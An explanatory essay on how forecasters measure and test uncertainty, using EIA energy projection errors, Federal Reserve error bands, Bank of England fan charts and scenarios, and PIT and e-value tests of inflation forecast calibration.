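Kaack and colleagues scaled errors by a standard deviation calculated from the errors themselves, while Shlyakhter used one derived from the scenario range. They largely agree on how often outcomes fall within that range. With u = 3.4, the range would contain 28% of outcomes. Shlyakhter also excluded about a quarter of the cases because their errors were too extreme, and including them lowers the figure to about 21%, compared with the 14% that Kaack and colleagues found in later Outlooks.

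However, ranges that are too narrow don't explain the whole tail. A normal curve 2.8 times as wide as stated would also put 28% of outcomes inside the range, but it would put only 0.03% of outcomes more than ten stated standard deviations away, compared with 3.7% in Shlyakhter's model. The difference could come from pooling sectors whose ranges were too narrow by different factors, just as pooling calm and crisis days can make tails look fat. Kaack and colleagues avoided this pooling by calculating a separate standard deviation for each quantity and horizon.

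Their score is also insensitive to extremes. If errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation scores less than 3% worse than the true distribution, although it badly understates the probability of extreme errors. Almost all of that difference in score comes from the middle of the distribution. Kaack and colleagues could not reject normality for most quantities, but with at most 31 errors per horizon, such a test can easily miss fat tails.

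The two studies' findings are compatible. A fitted normal distribution is a reasonable choice for a 90% interval based on twenty or thirty past errors, though its good ranking doesn't prove that its intervals contain 90% of outcomes. Neither study supports using the distribution for a one-in-a-thousand event.

### New laws and data centres

EIA adopted the approach of Kaack and colleagues in its 2022 evaluation, which lists standard deviations of past errors by horizon, using log errors for prices. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) examines trends across the cases instead of tabulating percentage errors. Energy use grew more slowly than projected, coal declined faster, and wind and solar grew faster. In some years, natural gas production exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case.

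Some of these errors were in the same direction for years. In the 2022 evaluation, 98% of the projections of coal-fired generation were too high. One cause of such bias is the assumption that laws won't change. The Reference case assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on schedule, but Congress repeatedly extended them. A forecaster could subtract the past bias from new projections, but the bias may not last. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, for example, ended tax credits for clean vehicles early rather than extending them.

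In 2026 EIA renamed the Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned readers not to regard it as the most likely case. EIA still builds the case the same way, so the errors in past Reference cases remain relevant to the new projections.

Electricity demand is now a test of that record. According to EIA, consumption was almost flat for 15 years and then grew an average of 2.1% a year over the last five. EIA projects growth of 0.9–1.6% a year to 2050, and data centres are a major factor. In its High Electricity Demand case, the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, when data centre servers use 818 billion kilowatt-hours a year, 84% more than in the central case.

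If consumption grew steadily at those rates, the highest case would be only about 7% above the lowest in 2035. The ten-year errors in electricity sales that Kaack and colleagues collected had a standard deviation of 8.0%, which gives a 90% interval from 12% below a projection to 15% above it. If consumption kept growing at 2.1% a year, in 2035 it would be about 5% above the highest case but still inside the 90% interval around any of the eleven cases. The errors cover outcomes only through 2015, before the recent surge, but they include the 1990s, when EIA's projections of electricity sales were also much too low.

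## Error bands and fan charts at two central banks

Central banks have about as few independent errors as EIA, because each year of growth or inflation happens only once. But some do attach probabilities to their forecasts. The US Federal Reserve calculates its ranges mechanically from past errors. The Bank of England also began with past errors in 1996, but its policymakers then adjusted the width and shape of the distribution by judgement. In April 2026 the Bank published scenarios without probabilities instead.

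### How the Federal Reserve sets the width

Every quarter, the participants in the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee project economic growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate the committee sets. The Federal Reserve publishes the median projection for each, with a band around it. Reifschneider and Tulip worked out how to set the width of such a band in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors* (2007). They updated the method after the financial crisis in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017).

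They use forecasts from six sources: the committee, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two surveys of mostly private forecasters. For each source, variable and horizon, they square the errors of the past 20 years, average the squares and take the square root to get the root mean squared error (RMSE). The RMSE equals the standard deviation of the errors if they average zero and is larger otherwise. They then average the RMSEs across sources, and the band is the median projection plus or minus that average.

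The committee's own record was not enough because its forecasts reached at most a year and a half ahead before late 2007, and it had changed its measure of inflation several times. Using other forecasters' errors makes sense only if those forecasters are about as accurate as the committee. They were, as RMSEs for the same variable and horizon usually differed by only one or two tenths of a percentage point.

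However, the correlations between different forecasters' errors were typically 0.85 to 0.98. If the correlation is 0.9 and the errors are normal, the squared errors have a correlation of 0.81. The 120 errors from six forecasters over 20 years then give an RMSE estimate only about as precise as 24 independent errors would.

The table compares the RMSEs for projections made around June, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is from the 2017 paper and is based on errors from 1996–2015. The second is from the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) and is based on errors from 2006–2025.

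| Variable | Same year | Next year | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in real GDP | 1.40 / 1.7 | 2.06 / 1.8 | 2.19 / 2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.39 / 0.9 | 1.26 / 1.4 | 1.80 / 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.75 / 1.0 | 1.04 / 1.6 | 1.04 / 1.4 |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.72 / 0.7 | 1.95 / 1.8 | 2.22 / 2.3 |

According to the consultancy Yardeni, the median projection in June 2026 was for 2.3% inflation in 2027. Adding and subtracting 1.6 percentage points gives a band from 0.7% to 3.9%, which extends from far below the Federal Reserve's 2% target to almost twice the target.

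The same-year figure for unemployment more than doubled. A single error of about 3.6 points could cause this if the other errors stayed the same size, and it most likely came in 2020, the pandemic year. The inflation band is also wider for 2027 than for 2028, although the more distant year should be at least as hard to predict. Sampling noise is a likely reason. In the 2017 paper, the June figures for two years ahead came from the Administration's forecasts alone, so each was based on at most 20 errors.

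### The 70% figure

If errors are normal and average zero, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation. Reifschneider and Tulip round this to 70%, because the data are too sparse to justify more precision. If the errors are independent, estimating the band's width from only 20 of them lowers the chance that the next one falls inside it only slightly, from 68% to 67%.

The errors of 1996–2015 roughly agree with this. Depending on the horizon, 63–78% of growth errors and 55–84% of inflation errors were within one RMSE. But this is a weak test, because the RMSE was calculated from the same errors. The committee's own forecasts from late 2007 onwards did about as well, with 72% of growth errors, 78% of unemployment errors and 75% of inflation errors inside the band, but these forecasts were also for years within the 20-year window.

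The Reserve Bank of Australia avoids assuming a normal distribution by ranking its signed errors from lowest to highest. With 20 errors, its 70% interval runs from the 4th to the 17th. That range contains 14 of the 20 past errors, but if past and future errors are exchangeable, the next one has only a 13 in 21 (62%) chance of falling inside it. The interval would have to run from the 3rd to the 18th to reach 70%. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer the RMSE partly because it varies less from sample to sample, the same advantage the normal distribution had with EIA's short records.

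### A crisis passing through the window

The 2007 paper used forecasts published from 1986 to 2006. From the late 1960s to 1984, the staff's errors in forecasting growth up to a year ahead were about 60% larger than afterwards, and their one-year-ahead inflation errors were 2.5 times as large. Reifschneider and Tulip left those years out, and acknowledged that they were assuming the calm since the mid-1980s would last.

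The paper is dated 19 November 2007, and a recession began the next month. At the longest horizons, its RMSE for unemployment was about 1 point, so a forecaster who expected 5% unemployment should not have been surprised by 4% or 6%. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. In the 2017 paper, the long-range RMSE for unemployment had doubled to about 2 points, and the RMSE for growth had risen from 1.5 to about 2. The RMSE for inflation was still about 1.

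To see how a crisis affects a 20-year window, suppose that errors in ordinary years are normal with an RMSE of 1 point, and that a crisis then causes one error of 5 points. The crisis itself falls far outside the band of ±1. Once it enters the record, the RMSE becomes

√((19 × 1² + 5²)/20) = 1.48.

For the next 20 years the band is about 48% wider than ordinary years require, so it contains 86% of their outcomes instead of 68%. Then the crisis drops out of the window and the band suddenly shrinks to ±1. If crises came every 25 years, the band would be narrow for the last five years of each cycle, including the year of the next crisis.

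The extra width wouldn't help much in another crisis either, since an error of 5 points is far outside ±1.48. The split conformal rule for 70% coverage would use the 15th smallest of the 20 error sizes. One crisis among them raises that value by only about 8%, to roughly 1.15. A band of ±1.15 contains about 75% of ordinary outcomes and misses the crisis, so its coverage averages 71% over the whole cycle.

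For the actual bands, the 2008 errors will leave the window in 2029, the 2009 errors in 2030 and the 2020 errors in 2041. As Reifschneider and Tulip point out, a 20-year window that contains one financial crisis implies that such crises happen once every 20 years.

The European Central Bank also publishes ranges based on past errors. As Reifschneider and Tulip described its method in 2017, it leaves out errors larger than two standard deviations and uses the average absolute value of the rest instead of the RMSE. This keeps the range stable, and the crisis in the example above would never affect it. But if errors are normally distributed, a range of plus or minus that average holds only about 53% of outcomes. Reifschneider and Tulip argue for the RMSE because large errors probably do disproportionate harm and so should count for more.

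The Federal Reserve supplements the bands with judgement but doesn't change their width. Each participant reports whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or about the same as in the past 20 years. From October 2007 to March 2013, large majorities said that uncertainty about growth and unemployment was higher. These answers began before the recession, so they were a useful warning, but they didn't show how much wider the bands should have been. From mid-2013, most participants said that uncertainty was about the same as in the past 20 years. By then those 20 years included the crisis, so the change in their answers may not mean that they expected smaller errors.

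### Interest rates near zero

A symmetric band does not suit an interest rate close to zero, because the rate has much more room to rise than to fall. If the median projection for two years ahead is 0.5% and the RMSE is 2.2 percentage points, the band runs from −1.7% to 2.7%, and a normal distribution puts 41% of the probability below zero.

The Federal Reserve solves this by cutting the band off at zero. The probability that the rate will fall within the remaining band, from zero to 2.7%, is then unclear. If rates could go negative as often as the normal distribution implies, the band would contain 43% of outcomes. If the Federal Reserve instead stopped at zero whenever it would otherwise have gone lower, those outcomes would count as inside the band, which would then contain 84%.

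Past errors are a poor guide when interest rates are near zero, because for most of 1996–2015 rates were well above zero and could fall a long way. Forecasters repeatedly predicted higher rates than occurred. At horizons of ten to thirteen quarters, 35–45% of outcomes were outside the band, all of them below it. An interval that copied this pattern would extend furthest downwards, which is the wrong direction when rates have little room to fall.

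Reifschneider and Tulip also decided against shifting the bands to correct for this bias, because forecasters should learn from their mistakes. Kaack and colleagues found that correcting energy projections for past bias usually made them worse, which supports that decision.

The FRED Blog gives a June 2026 median projection of 3.4% for 2028, so the band runs from 1.1% to 5.7% and does not reach the lower limit. The Federal Reserve warns that a band based on ordinary forecast errors is not strictly consistent with these projections, because each one is a participant's view of what the interest rate should be, given how they expect the economy to develop.

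### The Bank of England's fan chart

The Bank of England introduced its fan chart for inflation in 1996. Its shaded bands spread out from the latest figure, with the darkest band around the most likely path and lighter bands for less likely outcomes.

At each horizon, the chart shows a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the halves of two normal curves with different standard deviations at their common peak. If the peak is at m, the standard deviation is σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it, the density is

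f(x) = C · exp(−(x − m)²/(2σ₁²)) for x below m,

f(x) = C · exp(−(x − m)²/(2σ₂²)) for x above m,

where C = √(2/π)/(σ₁ + σ₂) makes the total probability equal to 1. The probability of an outcome below the peak is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean is √(2/π)(σ₂ − σ₁) above the peak.

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point below and 1.5 percentage points above. Inflation then has a 60% chance of exceeding 2%, and its mean is 2.4%. A 90% interval with a 5% chance of a miss on each side runs from about 0.5% to 4.6%.

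The Bank based the initial spread of its fan chart on past forecast errors. Its policymakers then judged whether the current outlook was more or less uncertain than usual, and whether the risks were greater on one side. They could therefore widen the fan as soon as they expected larger errors, whereas the Federal Reserve's band widens only after larger errors have occurred.

The disadvantage is that the probabilities are then only as good as the judgement. Reifschneider and Tulip cite psychological research showing that people, including experts, regularly underestimate uncertainty, often by a lot. They also cite a 2012 study by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld that cast doubt on the Bank's judgements about which side the risks were on.

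### The inflation of 2021–22

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return gradually to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the largest quarterly error at 8.2 percentage points, for the last quarter of 2022. Surprises in energy prices explain about half of that error. The Bank had based its assumed gas prices on financial markets, and its assumption for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below actual prices. Higher prices for other imported goods explain most of the rest.

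A band based on recent errors would have been far too narrow. In 2015–19 the RMSE of the Bank's inflation forecasts was 0.6 points both one and two years ahead, so the error of 8.2 points was almost 14 times as large. A symmetric 90% normal interval would have needed a standard deviation of about 5 points to contain it. Policymakers could have used judgement to widen the fan that much only if they had thought an energy shock of this size was plausible.

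Using other forecasters' errors, as the Federal Reserve does, would not have solved the problem. From 2015 to 2025, the average outside forecast of UK inflation a year ahead had an RMSE about 10% larger than the Bank's.

The US bands had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Between the 2017 paper and the 2026 report, the RMSE for year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 1.04 to 1.6. Two misses of nearly 4 points, each nearly four times the old RMSE, would produce that increase if the other errors had stayed the same size.

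A band calculated from errors that include the inflation surge is too wide for calm years. The Bank's two-year-ahead inflation errors had an RMSE of 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19, 4.9 in 2022–25 and 3.3 across 2015–25. If future errors are normally distributed with mean zero, a band of ±3.3 points would contain nearly every outcome in conditions like those of 2015–19, but only about half in conditions like those of 2022–25. It is therefore a 70% band only if the future has a similar mix of calm and turbulent years.

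The large errors also came mostly from a single episode. The Bank of England's analysis of forecasts since August 2021 covered 13 errors one year ahead and five three years ahead, and many of the forecast periods overlapped. The record shows that an episode like this can happen, but gives almost no evidence of how often.

### From probabilities to scenarios

The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his 2024 report, he called the conceptual foundations of the fan charts weak and recommended that the Bank stop publishing them.

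One difficulty is that the forecasts at the centre of the charts depended on assumptions that the policymakers didn't necessarily believe. The Bank assumes, for example, that its own interest rate will follow the path that financial markets expect. In August 2021 that path implied an increase of 0.45 points. The Bank then raised the rate by 5.15 points, partly in response to the inflation it had failed to forecast. A probability is hard to interpret if it applies only when interest rates follow a path that they probably won't follow.

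The *Forecast Evaluation Report*, published in January 2026, was part of the Bank's response to Bernanke. It examines the errors in the central forecasts and their causes, and the Bank released the data and code with it. It also describes how the Bank's forecasts used to represent the policymakers' "best collective judgement", but now a majority only has to agree that they are "reasonable baselines".

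In April, with war in the Middle East making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead of one forecast. Reuters (2026) reported that in Scenario A, the mildest, oil and gas prices follow the path markets expect, households cut their spending, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. Scenario C assumes much higher energy prices. The Bank gave no probabilities for the scenarios, according to the BBC (2026), although its governor, Andrew Bailey, said he put more weight on Scenario B.

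Scenarios make sense when most of the uncertainty comes from one identifiable cause. Inflation might be moderate if energy supplies recover and very high if they don't, with little chance of anything in between. A two-piece normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent this. Past errors also can't show how likely a particular war is to end soon. Scenarios let the Bank explain what it would do in each case, and it had already used them this way in August 2022, when it was unclear whether gas prices would stay high.

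But scenarios without probabilities are very hard to prove wrong. Whether inflation ends up near Scenario A or Scenario C, the Bank can say that it warned of this. Bailey's preference for Scenario B doesn't help much, because it could mean a probability of 40% or 90%. Readers may also treat the gap between the mildest and most severe scenarios as the range of likely outcomes, although the equivalent range in EIA's projections was far too narrow.

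In July 2026 the Bank considered whether its scenarios span the risks. This is worth checking, but scenarios can span the main risks without showing how likely each one is.

Checking stated probabilities against outcomes takes a long time. With ten independent yearly outcomes, a correct 70% band would contain five or fewer about 15% of the time. A decade of results might therefore not distinguish a correct 70% band from one that contains only half of outcomes in the long run.

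Dropping the central forecast also interrupts the error record. Bank of England staff still forecast inflation up to six months ahead, so the record continues for short horizons. For longer horizons, the Bank could use other forecasters' errors, as the Federal Reserve does. The Bank already surveys outside forecasters, and over the past decade their inflation forecasts were almost as accurate as its own.

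The Federal Reserve may change its approach too. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that its new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection in June. If the committee stopped publishing projections altogether, the other five sources would still supply errors for a band, but there would be no median projection to put it around.

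## Testing whether inflation forecast distributions were calibrated

A density forecast gives a probability distribution for an outcome, as the Bank of England's fan charts did for inflation. Such forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 10% of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile and half below the median. A distribution is easier to test than a single 70% band because the test can use each outcome's position in the distribution, not just whether it fell inside the band.

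### The probability integral transform

Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of at most x, and let y be the actual outcome. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is

z = F(y).

A PIT value of 0.9 means that the outcome was at the 90th percentile of the forecast distribution. The table shows five made-up inflation forecasts, all with normal distributions, and how their PIT values change if the forecaster gets the distributions wrong.

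| Forecast mean, standard deviation | Outcome | PIT | PIT if standard deviation halved | PIT if standard deviation doubled | PIT if mean 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, 1.0 | 1.2% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 2.5%, 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 3.0%, 1.0 | 4.0% | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 2.0%, 0.8 | 2.4% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 1.5%, 0.6 | 0.9% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

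If a forecast distribution is right, the outcome has a 20% chance of falling below the forecast's 20th percentile, a 30% chance of falling below its 30th, and so on. The PIT value is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the forecast, so PIT values from very different forecasts can go into one histogram. In the third column, one value falls in each fifth of the range.

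When the forecaster halves the standard deviations, the PIT values move towards 0 and 1. Over many forecasts this gives a U-shaped histogram, the sign of overconfidence. Distributions that are too wide give a hump in the middle. The values pile up on the right if the forecasts are too low and on the left if they are too high. Mitchell and Hall (2005) explain in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* that the density of the PIT values equals the true density of outcomes divided by the forecast density, so a bar twice the expected height means that outcomes in that part of the distribution were about twice as common as the forecasts implied.

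### Independence and overlapping forecasts

Forecast errors can be predictable even when the histogram of PIT values is flat. If the PIT values were all below 0.5 for five years and all above 0.5 for the next five, the histogram could be flat, but after a year or two anyone could have seen which way the next error would go. Diebold, Gunther and Tay therefore required in 1998 that the PIT values of one-step-ahead forecasts be independent as well as uniform. They built on a 1984 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid, who proposed judging forecasters by the sequence of forecasts they actually issued.

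In 2001 Berkowitz published a test of both requirements at once. It converts each PIT value to the point on a standard normal curve with the same percentile, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the original forecast is normal, this is simply the error divided by the stated standard deviation. The test then fits the equation

z*ₜ = μ + ρz*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where z*ₜ is the converted value and εₜ is normal noise with variance σ². For ideal forecasts μ = 0, ρ = 0 and σ = 1. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the fitted values instead of these. If the forecasts are ideal, it exceeds 7.8 about 5% of the time. The test detects bias, wrong widths and dependence, but Mitchell and Hall note that it sees departures from normality only through the mean and variance. It could miss fat tails if the overall variance were right.

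Forecasts made more than one period ahead will usually fail the independence requirement even if they are perfectly calibrated, because the same surprises affect neighbouring errors. A fair test can require independence only between forecasts whose periods don't overlap.

### Scores and sharpness

Sharpness is the narrowness of a forecast distribution. A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of inflation can be perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Forecasters usually aim to make the distribution as sharp as possible while keeping it calibrated, and scores measure both qualities in one number.

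The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, so higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Kaack and colleagues used for energy projections, is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Lower is better. The score is in the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one point it equals the absolute error.

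The logarithmic score penalises extreme misses much more heavily than the CRPS does. For a standard normal forecast, moving the outcome from the centre to five standard deviations away lowers the logarithmic score from −0.9 to −13.4, while the CRPS rises from 0.23 to 4.4, roughly in line with the distance. The logarithmic score is therefore better for someone who cares about the tails, but one bad miss can dominate its average.

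Suppose inflation has a standard deviation of 2 points around its long-run average, and a forecaster with good data can predict it with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The long-run distribution and the better forecast are both calibrated, but the average CRPS is 1.13 for the first and 0.56 for the second. If the better forecaster states a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1, the CRPS worsens by only 3%. A forecast can therefore score well and still be clearly miscalibrated, so economists test calibration separately.

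### Three assessments of the Bank of England

Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, tested 22 of the Bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts, published between August 1997 and November 2002. The errors averaged almost exactly zero and had a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, whereas the fan charts' standard deviations averaged 0.59. As a result, 15 of the 22 outcomes fell in the central half of the distribution, compared with the 11 expected if the forecasts were calibrated.

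The count is weak evidence by itself, because a fair coin gives at least 15 heads in 22 tosses 7% of the time. The forecasts also overlapped, and successive PIT values had a correlation of 0.53. For estimating an average, 22 such values give about as much information as seven independent ones.

Forecasts for the current quarter don't have this problem. Wallis had 26 of them, with almost no correlation between neighbouring PIT values. The four equally likely ranges of the forecast distribution contained 5, 9, 7 and 5 outcomes, which is close to uniform. These fan charts were about the right width until November 2001, when the Bank raised the standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.30.

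The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent British forecaster, overstated uncertainty much more than the Bank did. It published normal distributions with standard deviations taken directly from its past errors. For most of the period, its error record began in 1982 and included years of much higher inflation. The year-ahead standard deviations were as high as 2 points, but the actual errors had a standard deviation of 0.37. All seven year-ahead PIT values were between 0.43 and 0.69. The Institute later started its record in 1994 instead, which brought the stated uncertainty much closer to the errors. Wallis blamed the same problem for the Bank's wide fans, because the Bank's ten-year record reached back into an older monetary regime.

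Clements (2004), in *Evaluating the Bank of England density forecasts of inflation*, also used PIT tests. Galbraith and van Norden (2009), in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, report that Clements and an earlier study by Wallis found that forecasts for the current and next quarter fitted well, but year-ahead forecasts gave too much probability to high inflation. Wallis no longer found much asymmetry when the data ran to the end of 2003, because three outcomes that year were high.

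The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), by its staff members Elder, Kapetanios, Taylor and Yates, was more favourable. Its one-year-ahead counts were similar to Wallis's, with 15 of 24 outcomes in the central half of the forecast distribution. Two years ahead, 18 of 22 outcomes fell in the central half. If those outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecast would have at least 18 there only about 0.2% of the time. But they are not independent, because six years of data contain only three two-year periods that don't overlap.

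They also applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of PIT values below each level and the share expected under a uniform distribution. It did not reject the inflation forecasts at the first six horizons but rejected two of the last three at the 5% level. An extension of Berkowitz's test that allows for overlap rejected all of the last four. For economic growth, the short-range forecasts failed clearly, mainly because the statistics office later revised its growth figures. The Bank then widened those fans.

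The assessments differ mostly in how the economists interpreted similar numbers. Wallis considered the fall in inflation's volatility permanent enough to use in forecasts up to two years ahead. Elder and colleagues at the Bank of England replied that nobody could yet explain the fall, and that a risk may have been real even if it never materialised. The width of the inflation fan had already almost halved since 1998.

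Wallis was right that the fans had been too wide for the period he studied. But that period was unusually calm, and the Bank was right to doubt that the calm would last. Galbraith and van Norden report that the fans published in early 2008 gave little probability to what happened over the next year, during the financial crisis. Narrower fans would have given those outcomes even less probability.

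### An e-value as a bet

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes that the economist chooses the number of forecasts in advance and tests once. A central bank is more likely to check its forecasts repeatedly, especially after a large error, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. For example, if the bank applies an ordinary 5% test of an average after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

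Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel introduced tests without this problem in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). The tests use e-values, which work like bets against the forecaster. A sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on each forecast. Before the outcome is known, the sceptic predicts where the PIT value will fall by choosing a curve q(z) with an area of 1 under it. The capital is then multiplied by the height of the curve at the actual PIT value. If the PIT values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make money.

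A sceptic who thinks the forecast distributions are too wide might choose q(z) = 6z(1 − z), which is highest at z = 0.5. A PIT value of 0.5 multiplies the sceptic's capital by 1.5, and a value of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.54. The multiplier is the e-value for one forecast, and the capital is the cumulative e-value.

The test rejects calibration at the 5% level if the sceptic's capital reaches 20. Suppose the sceptic stops betting at that point. If the forecasts were calibrated and the capital still reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the sceptic's average final capital would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1. That would exceed the starting capital of 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, even if the sceptic checks the results after every forecast. To reject at the 1% level, the capital must reach 100.

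The curve 6z(1 − z) puts 69% of outcomes in the central half, close to the 15 in 22 that Wallis observed. If PIT values followed this curve and were independent, the sceptic's capital would typically grow by 13% per forecast and reach 20 after about 24 forecasts. Detecting a fan that is too wide by this much would take about six years of quarterly forecasts, or longer if the sceptic had to learn the right curve while betting.

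### Inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied these tests to forecasts of annual inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They generated the forecasts themselves by running each model month by month on past data, starting once 40% of the sample was available to train on. This gave 470 one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States from 1986, 305 for Switzerland from 2000 and 175 for the euro area from late 2010. All three series end in April 2025.

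They compared nine models:

- The normal no-change forecast is centred on the latest inflation rate, with a standard deviation based on all its past errors at that horizon.
- A rolling mean uses the average of the last 20 months as its centre, also with a normal distribution based on past errors.
- A second no-change forecast uses the last 20 inflation rates themselves as the distribution.
- An autoregression predicts the next change in inflation from the last one.
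- Three Bayesian vector autoregressions (BVARs) predict about 20 economic series from each other's recent values. They differ in their priors, the starting assumptions that can keep so many coefficients from fitting noise.
- A dynamic factor model condenses the same series into a few common factors.
- A distributional random forest uses many decision trees to build a distribution from similar past situations.

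The sceptic's curve came from the beta family, which can be humped, U-shaped or skewed. Grob and colleagues refitted it to the earlier PIT values before each new bet. For 12-month forecasts, they in effect used twelve sceptics, one for each calendar month, so that no sceptic bet on overlapping periods, and then averaged the results. This average is not a simple fair game, so the threshold rises by a factor of e × ln(h), where e is about 2.718 and h is the horizon in months. At 12 months, the 5% threshold is about 135.

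The table shows the highest cumulative e-value for four of the models, using the Minnesota prior for the BVAR.

| Model | US, 1 month | US, 12 months | Euro area, 1 month | Euro area, 12 months | Switzerland, 1 month | Switzerland, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *5% threshold* | 20 | 135 | 20 | 135 | 20 | 135 |
| Normal no-change | 1,870 | 40 | 1,210 | 12 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Autoregression | 18,200 | 6.3 | 200 | 205,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
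| Rolling mean | 2 × 10³⁴ | 3,530 | 3 × 10⁷ | 5.1 | 3 × 10⁹ | 9.3 |
| BVAR | 2 × 10²² | 7 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁵² | 203 | 3,640 |

Grob and colleagues conclude that the normal no-change forecast and the autoregression were surprisingly well calibrated. That is true relative to the BVARs, but both failed some of the tests. Across the twelve combinations of economy and horizon, the e-values reject the no-change forecast at the 5% level at least four times, the autoregression at least six times, and each BVAR at least ten times.

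The US evidence against the two simple models built up mostly in the 1990s, probably because their standard deviations still reflected the large errors of the 1970s, as with the National Institute's forecasts. In the euro area, the evidence at the one-month horizon came almost entirely from the inflation surge after the pandemic.

The BVARs' forecast distributions were too narrow. Their e-values rose most sharply during the financial crisis of 2008–09 in the United States and during 2021–22 in the euro area. For three-month forecasts in the euro area, the e-value of the BVAR with the Normal–Wishart prior crossed the threshold by mid-2021, more than a year before inflation peaked, so a central bank using the model would have had time to replace it. The distributions at longer horizons were probably too narrow partly because the models add up the variances of the monthly errors as if the errors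 were independent. If an error in one month tends to carry over into the next, the variance of the total error is larger than that sum.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject any of the BVARs at one month in any of the three economies. With 470 forecasts, it rejects only if there is a gap of about 6 percentage points somewhere in the distribution, and a few months with very large errors can't produce one. Such months affect the sceptic's bets much more. If the bets use a typical U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, a PIT value of one in a million multiplies the capital by 318. For a normal forecast, that is a miss of 4.75 standard deviations. An enormous e-value is therefore very strong evidence that the stated distribution is wrong, but the error may be mostly in the tails, and the 70% intervals may still be good.

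The e-value tests are much weaker at long horizons because each sceptic sees so few outcomes. In Switzerland, 51% of outcomes 12 months ahead fell outside the range of the 20 inflation rates that made up the second no-change forecast, compared with the 2 in 21, or about 10%, expected if a forecast of this kind were calibrated. Yet the e-value peaked at 35, far below the threshold.

### Errors that cancel

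A test on the full sample can miss errors that go in opposite directions in different periods. In the US one-month forecasts from the dynamic factor model, the distributions were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The two periods combined gave a nearly flat histogram, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject calibration at the 5% level, but the e-value reached almost 100,000 in the 1990s.

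The e-value then fell in the early 2000s, although the forecasts were still miscalibrated, because the direction of the miscalibration had changed and the sceptic was still betting that the forecasts were too wide. A falling e-value therefore doesn't mean that a forecast has improved. Grob and colleagues also plot the fitted curves for separate periods, which show the change of direction.

The Bank's central forecasts had a similar pattern of errors. Wallis studied its year-ahead fan-chart forecasts and found that inflation was below the median for most of those published from August 1998 to May 2001, and above it for all six published from August 2001. The average error was zero only because these two runs of errors offset each other.

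*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends tracking calibration over time for this reason. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, similarly argues that when the economy changes, tests of accuracy on rolling windows are more informative than one average over the full sample. However, short windows contain fewer forecast errors, so each result is less certain.

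### Calibrated but uninformative

Forecasts can also pass every calibration test while ignoring useful information. For US inflation 12 months ahead, neither the e-values nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the autoregression's calibration. Its average CRPS was 1.005, compared with 0.620 for the random forest. Grob and colleagues think the forest did better because it used inflation rates from further back.

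Galbraith and van Norden measured this directly for the Bank of England. They converted each fan chart into a probability p that inflation would stay at or below the Bank's target, and set x to 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The mean squared error of such forecasts splits into three parts:

E(p − x)² = Var(x) + E(p − E(x|p))² − Var(E(x|p)).

The first part is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecaster can't change. The second is calibration error, the gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the Bank stated it. The third is resolution, which is how much that frequency varies between the stated probabilities. A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency has no calibration error but also no resolution.

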